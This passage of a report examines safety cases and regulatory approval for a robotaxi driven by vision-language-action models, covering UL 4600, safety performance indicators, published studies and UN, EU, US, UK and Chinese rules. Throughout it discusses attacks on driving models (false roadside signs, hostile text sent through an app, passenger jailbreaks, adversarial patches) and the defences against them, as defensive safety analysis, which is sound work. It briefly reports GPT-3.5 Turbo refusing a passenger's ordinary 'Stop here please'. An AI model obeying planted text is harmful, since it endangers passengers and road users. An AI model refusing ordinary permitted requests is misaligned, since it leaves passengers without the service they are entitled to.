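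Measurements on models built for driving are less encouraging. In *NutVLM*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) developed a filter that looks for adversarial patches and noise in camera images. It covers suspected patches in grey and counters noise by adding corrective words to the prompt. They tested it on Dolphins, a model that answers questions about driving videos. Under the strongest attack, the filter raised the average score across six kinds of question from 40.86 to 41.74 out of 100. The average score on altered traffic signs rose from 52.48 to 56.31.

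Under the strongest attack, some scores fell, from 59.03 to 54.77 for questions about traffic lights and from 36.44 to 28.96 for detailed descriptions. The detector also made many mistakes sorting images into clean, patched and noisy ones, with an F1 of 0.74. If a robotaxi mistook a real sign for a patch, it would cover up information it needs.

Teymoorianfard and colleagues' clean-up of text prompts had a larger effect on Alpamayo, roughly halving successful attacks on its reasoning. They used fixed rules because correcting the text with another language model would take too long while driving. The rules apply to typed or transcribed prompts but not to words in the camera image.

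Language models can also make recognition of ordinary signs more robust. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned vision-language models to recognise signs, keep to the lane and detect vehicles. Attacks reduced their performance by less than 8% on average, compared with 33% to 74% for conventional networks. In a smaller test, *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used such models to help train sign classifiers. The test used one real speed-limit sign with two printed strips stuck to it, photographed at four distances and read by four networks. The new classifiers read the sign correctly in 12 of 16 cases, and the ordinary ones in 6.

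Both studies concern attacks that make a sign hard to recognise, but the false board is easy to read. Better recognition may only make the model more likely to follow it, as Burbano and colleagues suspected of GPT-4o.

A map lets the car check the board without interpreting its wording. Maps are reliable for permanent facts, such as the direction of a one-way street, but not for temporary changes. Waymo treats its maps as one more input and uses the computing power they save to handle new things such as a sudden detour. The Qualcomm engineers propose refreshing a car's map at least every 24 hours, but a map from last night can't show whether a road crew closed the street this morning. A live feed of closures from the road authority could show that, but it would give an attacker another channel to forge, so the security team would have to analyse it under ISO/SAE 21434.

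## Arguing the safety case under UL 4600

The robotaxi team now has a runtime checker, requirements for its model, and a record of known weaknesses with test results. None of these is enough on its own to show that the car is safe enough to carry passengers. UL 4600 requires the team to connect them in a safety case, so that other people can follow the reasoning from each test result to the conclusion that the car is acceptably safe.

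### A standard without a pass mark

UL 4600 has no pass/fail test for vehicles. According to UL, it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or prescribe any technology. The developer defines what "safe" means for the vehicle and then argues that the vehicle meets that definition. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that this gives the developer a lot of latitude, because a vehicle is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable, and the safety case itself defines what is acceptable.

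A safety case usually has the shape of a tree, with a claim such as "the robotaxi is acceptably safe in this city" at the top. Engineers break this claim down into narrower ones until they can support each directly with evidence, such as a test report or a design review. Many draw the tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has standard symbols for claims, reasoning steps and evidence.

*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) notes that ISO 26262 also requires a safety case, for functional safety, and that ISO 21448 offers example arguments for SOTIF. UL 4600 has a wider scope. Its safety case covers the "item", which includes the vehicle and anything else its safety depends on, such as infrastructure, maintenance and a cloud-based route planner.

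*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the standard is organised. Chapters 5 to 17 set out what the safety case must contain. Each numbered clause has a list of "prompt elements", which are topics to consider, not prompts for a language model. The standard classes each element as mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended or a pitfall. A team may leave out topics that do not apply to its vehicle.

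The lists are for checking the developer's thinking, not for designing the vehicle. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* quotes Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit: "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it."

Two groups then assess the safety case. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that experts on the development team examine its technical substance in a self-assessment. An independent assessor, who may work for the same company as the developers, mainly audits whether it is complete and traceable. The assessment report states how far the developer conforms to the standard, but the developer can keep the safety case confidential.

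UL published the current edition, the third, on March 17, 2023, adding coverage of autonomous trucks. According to the unofficial guide, updates would come every year or two, but as of early December 2026 there appears to be no fourth edition and no public proposal to add foundation models. Their omission matters less than it would in a standard written around particular methods, because UL 4600 applies to self-driving vehicles whatever technology they use.

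### What a car that reads and listens has to account for

The scope of UL 4600 (UL, 2023) covers most of what makes the robotaxi's inputs difficult. It includes misleading sensor data and inaccurate, incomplete or biased data used to train machine-learning models. It also includes reasonably foreseeable misuse and abuse, and the risks that occupants, pedestrians and other people create by accident or through "malicious physical acts".

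UL 4600's treatment of machine learning still reflects its use in cameras that detect objects. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) examined the draft put to a vote before publication. That draft required developers to support the claim that perception works acceptably with at least the rates of missed objects and false detections. Those rates would not show the error in the robotaxi's response to the false "ROAD CLOSED" board, because the board exists and detecting it counts as correct. The team has to add its own measure of whether the model should have acted on what it read.

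UL 4600 leaves the details of information security to other standards, but it requires a security plan and lists some security topics specific to self-driving vehicles. For hostile text that arrives through a messaging app, the team would still use ISO/SAE 21434 to analyse the attack and include the results in the safety case.

The second edition also added a requirement that an authorised occupant be able to get out on demand, unconditionally and safely, according to the list of changes in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022). If a passenger on a fast road says "I feel sick, stop here", the car can't simply refuse, but it can't safely let them out in a live lane either. The safety case therefore needs a claim about how soon the car can reach a place where the passenger can get out safely, with evidence for the roads it uses.

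To account for unknowns, UL describes its requirements as necessary but "possibly not sufficient" and its lists as non-exhaustive. A team therefore cannot use a hazard's absence from the lists to claim that it was irrelevant. The standard also requires safety performance indicators, described below, which are measurements that can reveal a false claim after the team has written it.

### Inputs between safety and security

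The safety case has to cover the whole vehicle, so a hazard does not disappear because another standard deals with its cause. This makes the most difference for the inputs that ISO 21448 leaves in dispute:

| Input | ISO 21448 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger insists that the car is an ambulance | Probably excluded as feature abuse | In scope as foreseeable misuse or abuse |
| Stranger puts up a false board | Covers the weakness but excludes the threat | In scope as a malicious physical act |
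| Hostile text arrives through an app | Covers the weakness but excludes the threat | Security details excluded, but the effect on the vehicle still needs a claim |

A developer might try to remove such inputs by excluding them from the operational design domain (ODD). UL 4600 then requires the developer to argue that the exclusion itself does not lead to unacceptable risk. UL's example is a vehicle whose ODD excludes snow. Unforecast snow may still fall during a trip, so the developer argues that the car can stop safely in its lane and that snow is rare enough there for the risk from such stops to be acceptable.

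Neither part of that argument works well for hostile signs. The robotaxi can't stop when it leaves an ODD that excludes hostile signs, because it can't tell the false board from a genuine one. The developer can't rely on hostile signs having been rare either, since anyone can put up more boards. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, raises a related problem with the usual definition of a safety case, which ties it to a specific application and environment. Somebody or something has to make sure that no one misuses or abuses the system, and the robotaxi has no driver to do this.

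UL 4600 also highly recommends summing the risks of the whole item, whereas carmakers in practice tend to reduce the risk of each hazard separately until none is unreasonable. Wrong turns, needless stops and harmful detours caused by text might each look tolerable while their total risk exceeds what the developer said was acceptable.

UL 4600 covers operation without human supervision, so it is little help with a VLA that a driver has to watch, such as XPENG's VLA 2.0. A safety case under UL 4600 also cannot take credit for what a remote operator contributes to the driving. If the robotaxi asks an operator to confirm a diversion, the team can use UL 4600 to argue that the car sends the question and responds to the answer correctly, but it needs a separate argument that the operator will answer well.

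UL 4600 covers the car's response to a remote operator's commands, and there is no good reason to treat its response to a passenger's commands differently. A developer would therefore have only a weak argument that the risk from a passenger changing the car's speed by voice is out of scope because the passenger is partly driving.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 requires the use of safety performance indicators (SPIs) to detect errors in the safety case. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an SPI as a measured value with a threshold that supports or falsifies a particular claim. How smoothly the robotaxi takes corners matters to passengers, but it isn't an SPI unless a safety claim depends on it. The number of wrong-way turns per million kilometres becomes an SPI when the team sets a limit for it and links that limit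 to a claim.

If the value crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the team has to correct the car or the argument. One incident may not be enough to cross it. If the safety case allows one event in 100 million kilometres, the team has to check the whole fleet's record to decide whether an event was the permitted one or part of a trend.

A claim can, however, be false while its SPI stays within the limit. For example, an SPI that counts wrong-way turns would not reveal that a model obeys false boards if nobody has yet put one up in the city where it drives. Ratiu and colleagues therefore distinguish lagging indicators, which record harm and other past events, from leading indicators, which reveal a weakness beforehand. Unexpected fail-safe activations are one leading indicator. A note in UL 4600 rules out relying on lagging indicators alone.

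Wagner and Carlan suggest that leading indicators can also help a team find triggering conditions under ISO 21448. For the robotaxi, a cluster of rejected paths at one junction might lead engineers to a misleading board that no one had reported. But Wagner and Carlan concede that confidence in SPIs is low at launch, even if every value is within its limit, because there is little data.

SPIs are also only as good as the claims a team attaches them to. Ratiu and colleagues list eleven objections to the argument for using SPIs, including that there may be no sufficient set of indicators in an open world, that a large safety case has more claims than engineers can monitor, and that a response may come too late to prevent losses. They propose "meta-SPIs", which monitor the indicators themselves. One of these detects a loss that occurred without warning from the indicators lower in the tree.

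### Complete on paper, weak in evidence

The main objection to UL 4600 is that a team can address every topic and still have a poor safety case. The standard does not fix the acceptable risk, the developer defines "safe", and the independent assessor looks mainly for gaps and broken links in the case. For example, a claim that the model refuses dangerous instructions might rest on 30 test sentences that the developer chose, and the assessor would still find a claim, an argument and evidence that are properly connected.

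Self-assessors work for the developer and may share the assumptions of the colleagues who wrote the case, so they may miss the weak evidence that defenders expect them to catch. Relying on SPIs to expose a false claim in service leaves passengers and other road users bearing the risk while the data comes in. Wagner and Carlan warn against setting low initial goals on the argument that later updates will fix the problems.

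UL 4600 still has an advantage over ISO 21448 despite this objection. A weak argument about jailbreaks is better than none, because a reviewer can see that it rests on 30 sentences. But UL 4600 only ensures that the team addresses the hazard. How well it is addressed depends on the team, and two published arguments for cars that take language instructions differ greatly in how well they address it.

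### Safety case patterns from SimLingo

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, built part of a safety case for SimLingo, a research VLA that relies on a camera and follows language instructions. It drives in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They call their method RAISE, and it has four main steps:

1. Engineers list the system's functions and the situations in which it operates, then work out what could happen if each function failed. SimLingo has five functions, one of which is rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, such as overtaking, reversing and approaching an intersection. That gives up to 45 combinations.
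2. They add "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction. Ordinary hazard analysis covers only what goes wrong.
3. They prepare reusable argument patterns with blanks to fill in. One pattern supports the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other supports the claim that it accepts adequate ones.
4. They fill in the patterns and break the claims down by situation until evidence from the system's documentation can support each one.

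The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. The safety case lists the conditions under which this claim should hold, including that the car drives in the simulator, uses a camera as its sensor, and meets vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly.

Pairing the two patterns is a good idea, because a model that refused every request would satisfy the first claim and still be dangerous, for example if a passenger reported smoke in the cabin. Yu and colleagues argue for accepting safe instructions on the weaker ground that SimLingo would otherwise collect too many penalty points in the simulator, but a safety case should connect the claim to a possible injury.

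The larger problem is that Yu and colleagues report no test results for how often SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions or accepts safe ones. They also conclude that whether an instruction is safe depends heavily on context, so someone has to label instructions explicitly as safe or dangerous. Nine situations are a manageable number, but labelling by situation alone would not be enough, because "turn left" can be safe or deadly at the same intersection depending on who is coming.

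Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and adversarial instructions to future work, along with conflicts between visual and audio input. The robotaxi team would need to make other changes to the patterns before using them for the false board. The patterns cover instructions from users, but the board's instruction did not come from anyone in the car. The condition that other people behave randomly would also have to change, because someone who chooses the worst possible junction for a board is not behaving randomly.

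### A steering study that undermines its own argument

Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, built a smaller argument and tested parts of it. Their top claim concerns a driving feature that a language model controls, within a defined vehicle and area of use. They then examined one hazardous event, delayed steering, which could occur because the model is misaligned with what people intend or because it responds too slowly.

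The safety case addresses misalignment in three stages: choosing a model, evaluating it, and adding guardrails. For slow responses, it relies on computing hardware, the choice of model, and continuous testing and monitoring. The diagram of the argument marks some parts as incomplete, such as how a safety monitor for misalignment would work. Many guardrails are plain-text instructions to the model, which other researchers have compared to a fox guarding a henhouse.

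The evidence comes from the Talk2Drive experiment, which used 30 spoken commands. Response times run from speech to driving script, except where marked in the table.

| Model | Mean response (s) | Slowest response (s) | Agreement with keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 | 4.6 | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 (model only) | 105.1 | 19 of 30 |

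The slowest responses of the three faster models are too slow for urgent steering. At 50 km/h, a car travels 64 metres in 4.6 seconds. Feakins and colleagues also tried Gemini 3 Pro Preview but gave up because it took too long.

They conclude that models which reason before answering are entirely unsuitable for cars. Their evidence comes from general-purpose models that were not built for driving, so it is a good argument against putting a general-purpose chatbot in the control loop, but not against reasoning in general. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 also reasons first, and its delay on city streets was only 99 milliseconds.

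Speech recognition introduced errors before the language model received any input. On average, the recogniser got 9% to 17% of words wrong, depending on the run. In one case, it dropped the first word of "You drive too aggressively", which turned a complaint into something like a request. All four models chose the script for adjusting speed, but that label does not show whether the car would slow down or speed up. In another case, the recogniser transcribed "I want to leave easily after the event" in Welsh, and the model still chose a parking script. In a third, it transcribed a request to wait for an oncoming vehicle as just "you", and the model issued a command to stop.

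In the last two cases, the output matched the keyword rule, so a test that checked only the final action would have recorded a success. These cases should not count in a safety case as evidence that the car understands passengers. The output may have been a guess based on the scenario, and the same guess could be wrong on the next trip.

Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that testing thirty commands can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens. They list prompt injection, hallucination and sycophancy as further risks but did not test them. They also note that they spoke the commands live in each run, so the models did not all receive the same text, and part of the difference in the models' results may come from the microphone or the speech recogniser.

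Choosing delayed steering as the hazardous event creates another gap in the argument. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal of "Stop here please" could reasonably count as a delayed response. But all four models answered "Please speed up" with a lane change, so the car would have made the wrong manoeuvre, possibly on time. The argument therefore does not cover some of the most worrying results.

Still, this study is more useful to the robotaxi team than the SimLingo case, even though its tree is narrower and unfinished, because its experiment gives specific reasons to doubt specific claims. An auditor who checked only whether every claim had some support might prefer SimLingo's tidier tree, which is what critics of broad safety cases fear.

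### Using ISO/TS 5083 alongside

UL 4600 leaves the team to find its own risk figures and test methods, and ISO/TS 5083 can help. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) describes UL 4600 as providing the claim-based structure that connects the vehicle, its infrastructure and the developer's processes, and ISO/TS 5083 as covering design, verification and validation, with risk criteria and metrics, monitoring after release, and cybersecurity.

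ISO/TS 5083 also has its own notion of a safety case, as proof of acceptable safety for specific features in specific environments. A team could therefore write one safety case for both, with the risk criteria from ISO/TS 5083 in the claims near the top and its layered tests supplying evidence at the bottom. (ISO/PAS 8800 has an example argument for the AI system, which could form a branch of the same tree.)

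Mudunuri and colleagues argue that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for Levels 3 to 5, and that the two newer documents close the gap. This is fair if the gap is the lack of an argument for the complete vehicle, but too optimistic for a car that obeys text, because the robotaxi team still has to decide whom the car should obey and how large an attack to assume.

### One branch for the robotaxi

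The branch starts with the claim "text in the scene cannot cause a hazardous manoeuvre". No amount of testing can support "cannot", so the team should replace it with the earlier target of at most 10⁻⁸ hazardous manoeuvres per kilometre, or 0.04 a day for a fleet that drives 4 million km a day. The fleet must stay within this limit even during the assumed attack at ten junctions, when the model outputs 5,000 wrong turn commands a day.

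The branch covers turns that the map prohibits. Legal detours need a branch of their own, because the runtime checker accepts them.

| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The team has identified the prohibited turns that text could cause | STPA, plus a list of one-way streets and closed turns in the service area |
| Ordinary text without authority rarely changes the planned path | 123,000 independent scenes from the fleet's log without a violation |
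| The checker rejects prohibited turns, whatever the text says | A design review showing that no text reaches the checker, and 375,000 simulated trials without a miss |

The logged scenes support the claim only for ordinary driving. During the attack, the claim depends on the checker, which may miss at most eight wrong turns in a million.

A defeater is a reason to doubt an argument even if its evidence is correct. One defeater here is that rejecting the turn may itself create a hazard. When the checker rejects a path and no other path passes, the fallback may brake in a live lane. If only one in 1,000 of the 5,000 daily rejections led to a dangerous stop, the board would cause five hazardous manoeuvres a day, 125 times the limit, even if it caused no wrong turns. A row of stationary robotaxis could also delay an ambulance. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* cites 74 reports from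 San Francisco's fire department of robotaxis interfering with its work.

The team can answer this by adding a subclaim that the fallback is safe and splitting the allowance equally. The checker may then miss four turns in a million, and at most four rejections in a million may end in a dangerous stop. At 97.5% confidence for each, the team needs about

3.7 / (4 × 10⁻⁶) = 925,000

trials of the checker and as many of the fallback, all without a failure. The trials must be independent, and those of the fallback need realistic traffic behind the car.

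The other defeater is that the map may be wrong at the junction an attacker chooses, and the checker would then accept every wrong turn there. The simulated trials would not reveal this if the simulator uses the same map.

An obvious leading SPI would also miss the error. Suppose the team counts how often the checker rejects a path near unofficial text. The second subclaim allows at most three changed paths in 100,000 texts, and the cars read ten texts per kilometre, so the fleet should have no more than

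4,000,000 × 10 × 3 × 10⁻⁵ = 1,200

rejections a day. An attack that caused 5,000 would cross this threshold clearly. But where the map is wrong, the checker rejects nothing and the count stays normal while cars drive into oncoming traffic. The meta-SPI proposed by Ratiu and colleagues would expose the problem, but only after a loss.

The team therefore needs evidence that does not come from the map. It could survey each junction before adding it to the service area. It could also use an SPI that compares the map with observed traffic, for example by counting streets that the map lets the robotaxi turn into but where lidar regularly detects vehicles moving only in the opposite direction. That might reveal the error within hours on a busy street, but on a street with three cars a day, the team would have to rely on the survey or keep the robotaxi from turning there until it had enough observations.

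## Getting approval from certifiers and regulators

After finishing its safety case, the robotaxi team must still meet legal requirements before putting the car on the road. In some countries a public authority has to examine the evidence first, while in others the manufacturer declares that the car complies with the law. Private certifiers also assess companies and products against the standards. Their certificates can help persuade a customer or regulator, but most cover less than a passenger might assume.

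### What a certificate covers

For many certificates, an auditor checks that a company's engineers have suitable procedures, follow them and keep records. For example, NVIDIA announced in January 2025 that the certifier TÜV SÜD had certified its engineering processes for automotive chips and software against ISO/SAE 21434. This is evidence that NVIDIA analyses attacks systematically, but not that any particular model resists them.

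An assessor can also examine a component, such as a chip or a trained model, but the result depends on assumptions about the rest of the car. A supplier might show that its vision-language-action model rarely follows hostile text, assuming that only the carmaker writes the model's text prompt. If the carmaker later adds passengers' messages to the prompt, the assessment no longer applies.

ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 largely let developers set the thresholds, so conformity with either document doesn't establish a particular level of safety. As of early December 2026, no public certificate for either document appears to state how often a driving model follows hostile text. A buyer would need the assessment report behind the certificate to learn which version of the model the assessor examined and how hard anyone tried to mislead it.

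These standards and UL 4600 are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. For example, a carmaker can write ISO/PAS 8800 into a supplier's contract. Regulators also consult the standards without making them binding. A UN working group on AI included all three in the references it collected in April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of papers on vehicle regulation. The database's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the group heard a presentation on ISO/PAS 8800 in June and plans to submit a formal document a year later. The group has limited its use cases to driving functions, so a cabin assistant may fall outside them even if it can pass requests to the driving model.

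Vehicle approval is a public authority's decision that a type of vehicle meets the legal requirements. In October 2026, Britain proposed discussing whether a supplier could obtain this approval for a driving system separately from the car. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the expected benefits as independent audits and fewer repeated assessments. The difficulties include dividing the requirements between supplier and carmaker, suppliers withholding information, and unclear legal responsibility. Hostile text makes the requirements especially hard to divide, because the supplier trains the model but the carmaker decides which text reaches it.

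### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

On June 24, 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two matching sets of rules. UN Regulation No. 185 provides for type approval under a 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries in a 1998 agreement, including the United States, Canada and China, which have to write its requirements into their own law.

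Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on July 30 that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. Blocking it would take objections from 13 of the 62 parties. More than half of the parties took part in the June vote, which was unanimous. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the secretary of the responsible UN working party expects the regulation to enter into force in January 2027. Countries that apply it will then recognise one another's approvals.

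The manufacturer needs a safety case and a safety management system, which is an organised way of finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a type-approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation No. 185, while the global technical regulation allows for a designated assessor. Evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The authority can also ask for demonstrations, audits or extra tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The rules set few fixed pass marks. Japan's representative told the UN forum in March that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

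Several general provisions apply to the false "ROAD CLOSED" board. The car's driving must not cause collisions, and the car must comply with traffic rules, which a wrong-way turn breaches whatever led to it. Paragraph 7.3.2.14 in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* also requires the safety concept for the automated driving system (ADS) to describe how the manufacturer chose scenarios to cover "the reasonably foreseeable situations and conditions that the ADS will encounter".

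A roadworks sign left behind by mistake is clearly foreseeable. A sign written to mislead driving models probably is too, now that researchers have published experiments with such signs. The rules' wording on foreseeability doesn't depend on motive, so it avoids much of the dispute over the scope of ISO 21448. It remains doubtful, as it does under the EU's rules, whether text that only an optimiser would find is foreseeable. Jailbreaks by passengers are easier to classify, because the rules also require safeguards against foreseeable misuse.

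The robotaxi team might argue that false detours fall outside the rules, which cover the dynamic driving task. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* notes that this task does not include choosing a destination or planning a route, and a false detour sign that sends the car along permitted streets arguably affects only the route. The argument is weak when the model decides at the junction whether the road ahead is closed, because interpreting the road is part of driving.

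The benchmark of a "competent and careful human driver" leaves more room for disagreement, because a careful person might also believe the board, but that person's mistake would not be repeated across a whole fleet. The draft guidance lets manufacturers choose how to apply the benchmark and favors no single approach, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The robotaxi team should therefore apply it to the whole fleet during an attack, but another manufacturer could compare one car with one driver.

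The UN forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Britain has pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision. An authority's expertise may therefore greatly affect how thoroughly it examines hostile text.

### Cybersecurity approval under UN Regulation No. 155

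UN Regulation No. 155 applies alongside the driving rules. The manufacturer first gets a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for up to three years, and then gets approval for each vehicle type. To get that approval, it has to assess the threats listed in an annex and any other relevant risks, and show how it deals with them. Manufacturers can use ISO/SAE 21434 to organise this work, so the robotaxi team could reuse its ratings of the board and the hostile message.

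The message clearly belongs in the application, but it is less certain that the painted board does. Regulation No. 155 defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and paint on a board doesn't directly interfere with any component. Still, the duty to assess other relevant risks is a good reason to include the board, especially if the security team has already rated its risk as critical. The passenger who persuades the car to speed fits least well in the application, but should appear in the safety case in any event.

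One authority may issue the management certificates and another may approve the vehicle. A proposal before the UN would require a single authority to do both. According to GlobalAutoRegs, three industry associations objected that this would mean approving the same management system two or three times. Their concern about paperwork is reasonable, but if the authorities are separate, each could assume that the other has examined the board.

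Authorities in other countries have a limited chance to notice such an omission. According to the guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, an authority must share its cybersecurity information at least 14 days before granting a first approval under Regulation No. 155, and other authorities have 14 days to comment. An authority that has dealt with prompt injection could warn one that has not. But if the authority shares the information only 14 days ahead, the comments may arrive on the day of approval.

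### EU type approval and the AI Act

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) already sets out the EU's own procedure for driverless vehicles. A national authority audits the manufacturer's safety management and assesses its safety concept. The robotaxi would qualify as a vehicle that carries passengers in a predefined area. As under the UN rules, the authority would have to consider the false board mainly because of the duty to cover "reasonably foreseeable critical situations".

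The EU regulation also contains an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. At an average of 30 km/h, that is 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per kilometre. The robotaxi team's target for text is 10⁻⁸ hazardous manoeuvres per kilometre, which would meet the figure if a third of those manoeuvres killed one person each and nothing else about the car caused deaths. Because other parts of the car can also fail, the proportion of manoeuvres that are fatal would have to be far lower than a third to meet the figure.

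The authority runs its own tests, and the European Commission (2025) has published guidance on those tests and on the ODD. The robotaxi team could therefore expect questions about which languages and roadside texts its ODD includes.

The limit on vehicle numbers may be a more immediate problem. The procedure at first covered only small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. If each robotaxi drives 400 km a day, a fleet that covers 4 million km a day needs 10,000 cars, which would take almost seven years to supply at that rate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the procedure in March. According to *EU ADS Type Approval* (2026), a guide on a personal website, the amendment begins to lift the limit for automated valet parking.

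The EU's AI Act applies to cars mostly through vehicle law. Its requirements for high-risk AI include, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make a model err. These requirements don't apply to cars directly, but the Commission has to take them into account when it adopts new vehicle rules on AI safety components. Approval authorities would therefore assess protection against hostile prompts under an amended vehicle regulation, not through a separate AI certificate for the car.

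The company that supplies the foundation model may have its own duties. If its general-purpose model poses what the AI Act calls systemic risk, the supplier must carry out and document adversarial testing. But a supplier testing whether its model helps with weapons or cyberattacks would have little reason to test whether it steers a car the wrong way down a one-way street in a particular city.

Cars with a supervising driver are approved under different rules. The UN rules for driver-assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, keep the driver responsible for controlling the car. A manufacturer of a supervised VLA could therefore count the driver as one protection against a false board, but would still have to show that the driver can realistically notice the wrong turn and correct it in time.

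### The United States, Britain and China

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve vehicles before sale. No federal standard sets performance requirements for a complete automated driving system, so no federal regulator has to examine the false board beforehand. NHTSA can act later if a defect creates an unreasonable risk, and states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads.

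NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) sought public comment in January on how the global technical regulation might fit American law. Each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to begin incorporating all or part of the regulation, or to explain in writing why it can't. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 31, 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and work zones. The work-zone chapter would be a natural place to address the false board, but manufacturers wouldn't have to follow the advice.

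Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle as self-driving, in addition to the usual vehicle approval, and makes a named company responsible for how it drives. A driverless taxi service also needs a licensed operator. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The Act requires safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An earlier report by the Law Commissions compared this standard with two others, including "safer than the average human driver", and recorded the view that all three were too low.

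An adversarial prompt would matter for approval in Britain if it could prevent the car from meeting Britain's safety principles for automated vehicles. The company seeking authorisation would have to present evidence on this, and the government would judge it. The licensed operator could better explain how staff respond when several cars report the same unexpected road closure.

China has gone further towards detailed national requirements. Its mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, published on July 30, covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It applies to new vehicle types from July 1, 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry, which controls approval of new vehicle models, said beforehand that the rules would strengthen user training and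 information to help prevent "misuse and abuse".

Including abuse helps cover the passenger who tries to jailbreak the robotaxi, because ISO 21448 probably excludes that passenger. Training passengers is unlikely to help much, though, since someone who tries this already knows that the car should not speed. Training would also do nothing about a stranger's board. The manufacturer would have to address the board through the car's driving behaviour and China's separate mandatory standard on vehicle cybersecurity.

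### The certification debate

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed regulating automotive AI mainly through how companies manage it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the proposal is for an AI management system that covers data, development, testing, changes and monitoring. It would build on existing standards, including ISO 21448, and would avoid product-specific AI tests and a new approval for each model update. For hostile text, a duty to keep searching for new wordings would go out of date more slowly than a legally specified set of, say, 50 test signs, because developers could train their models on those signs.

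However, a company can follow its process faithfully and still produce a model that obeys the board. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, raised much the same objection to the safety management rules, writing that process regulation "does not establish a safety performance floor". Auditors may also miss a poor process. An earlier proposal to the UN forum, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, warned that approval authorities and their testing organisations lack a frame of reference for auditing AI development. A process audit would be more convincing if the company also had to report how often attacks succeeded and how many attempts the testers made.

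In comments on a draft of the EU rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) accepted that authorities would assess the manufacturer's acceptance criteria, but argued that regulators should set the acceptable safety levels themselves. The figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour only partly meets that demand, because it is indicative and manufacturers may use another measure. It also does not specify how large an attack to assume, which can matter more than the figure itself for hostile text.

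Carmakers are wary of mandatory outside assessment. The draft global regulation required an independent review of the safety case, but the Alliance complained that the draft did not specify whether the reviewer had to come from another organisation. The Alliance asked regulators to accept sufficiently separate reviewers within the company. It also argued that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft proposed, that reviews could expose trade secrets, and that nobody had settled who is liable if a reviewer approves an unsafe system.

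The shortage of assessors is a serious objection to external review of every part of a safety case, but a weaker one to an external search for hostile text. Two competent teams should measure much the same braking distance, whoever employs them, but they may find different sentences that mislead a model. An outside team could search for such sentences for a few weeks without reading the whole safety case, which would also expose fewer trade secrets. It would be reasonable to make at least this external search mandatory.

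It is also unclear whether anyone can yet assess an end-to-end learned driver. Japan told the UN working group in October that such systems offer limited insight into their decisions, that their behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. It proposed identifying the issues, discussing possible requirements and then amending the rules, rather than ruling out approval. NHTSA expressed a broader doubt in January 2025, saying in a passage quoted by the Alliance that "the data, methods, and metrics" needed for performance standards "do not yet exist".

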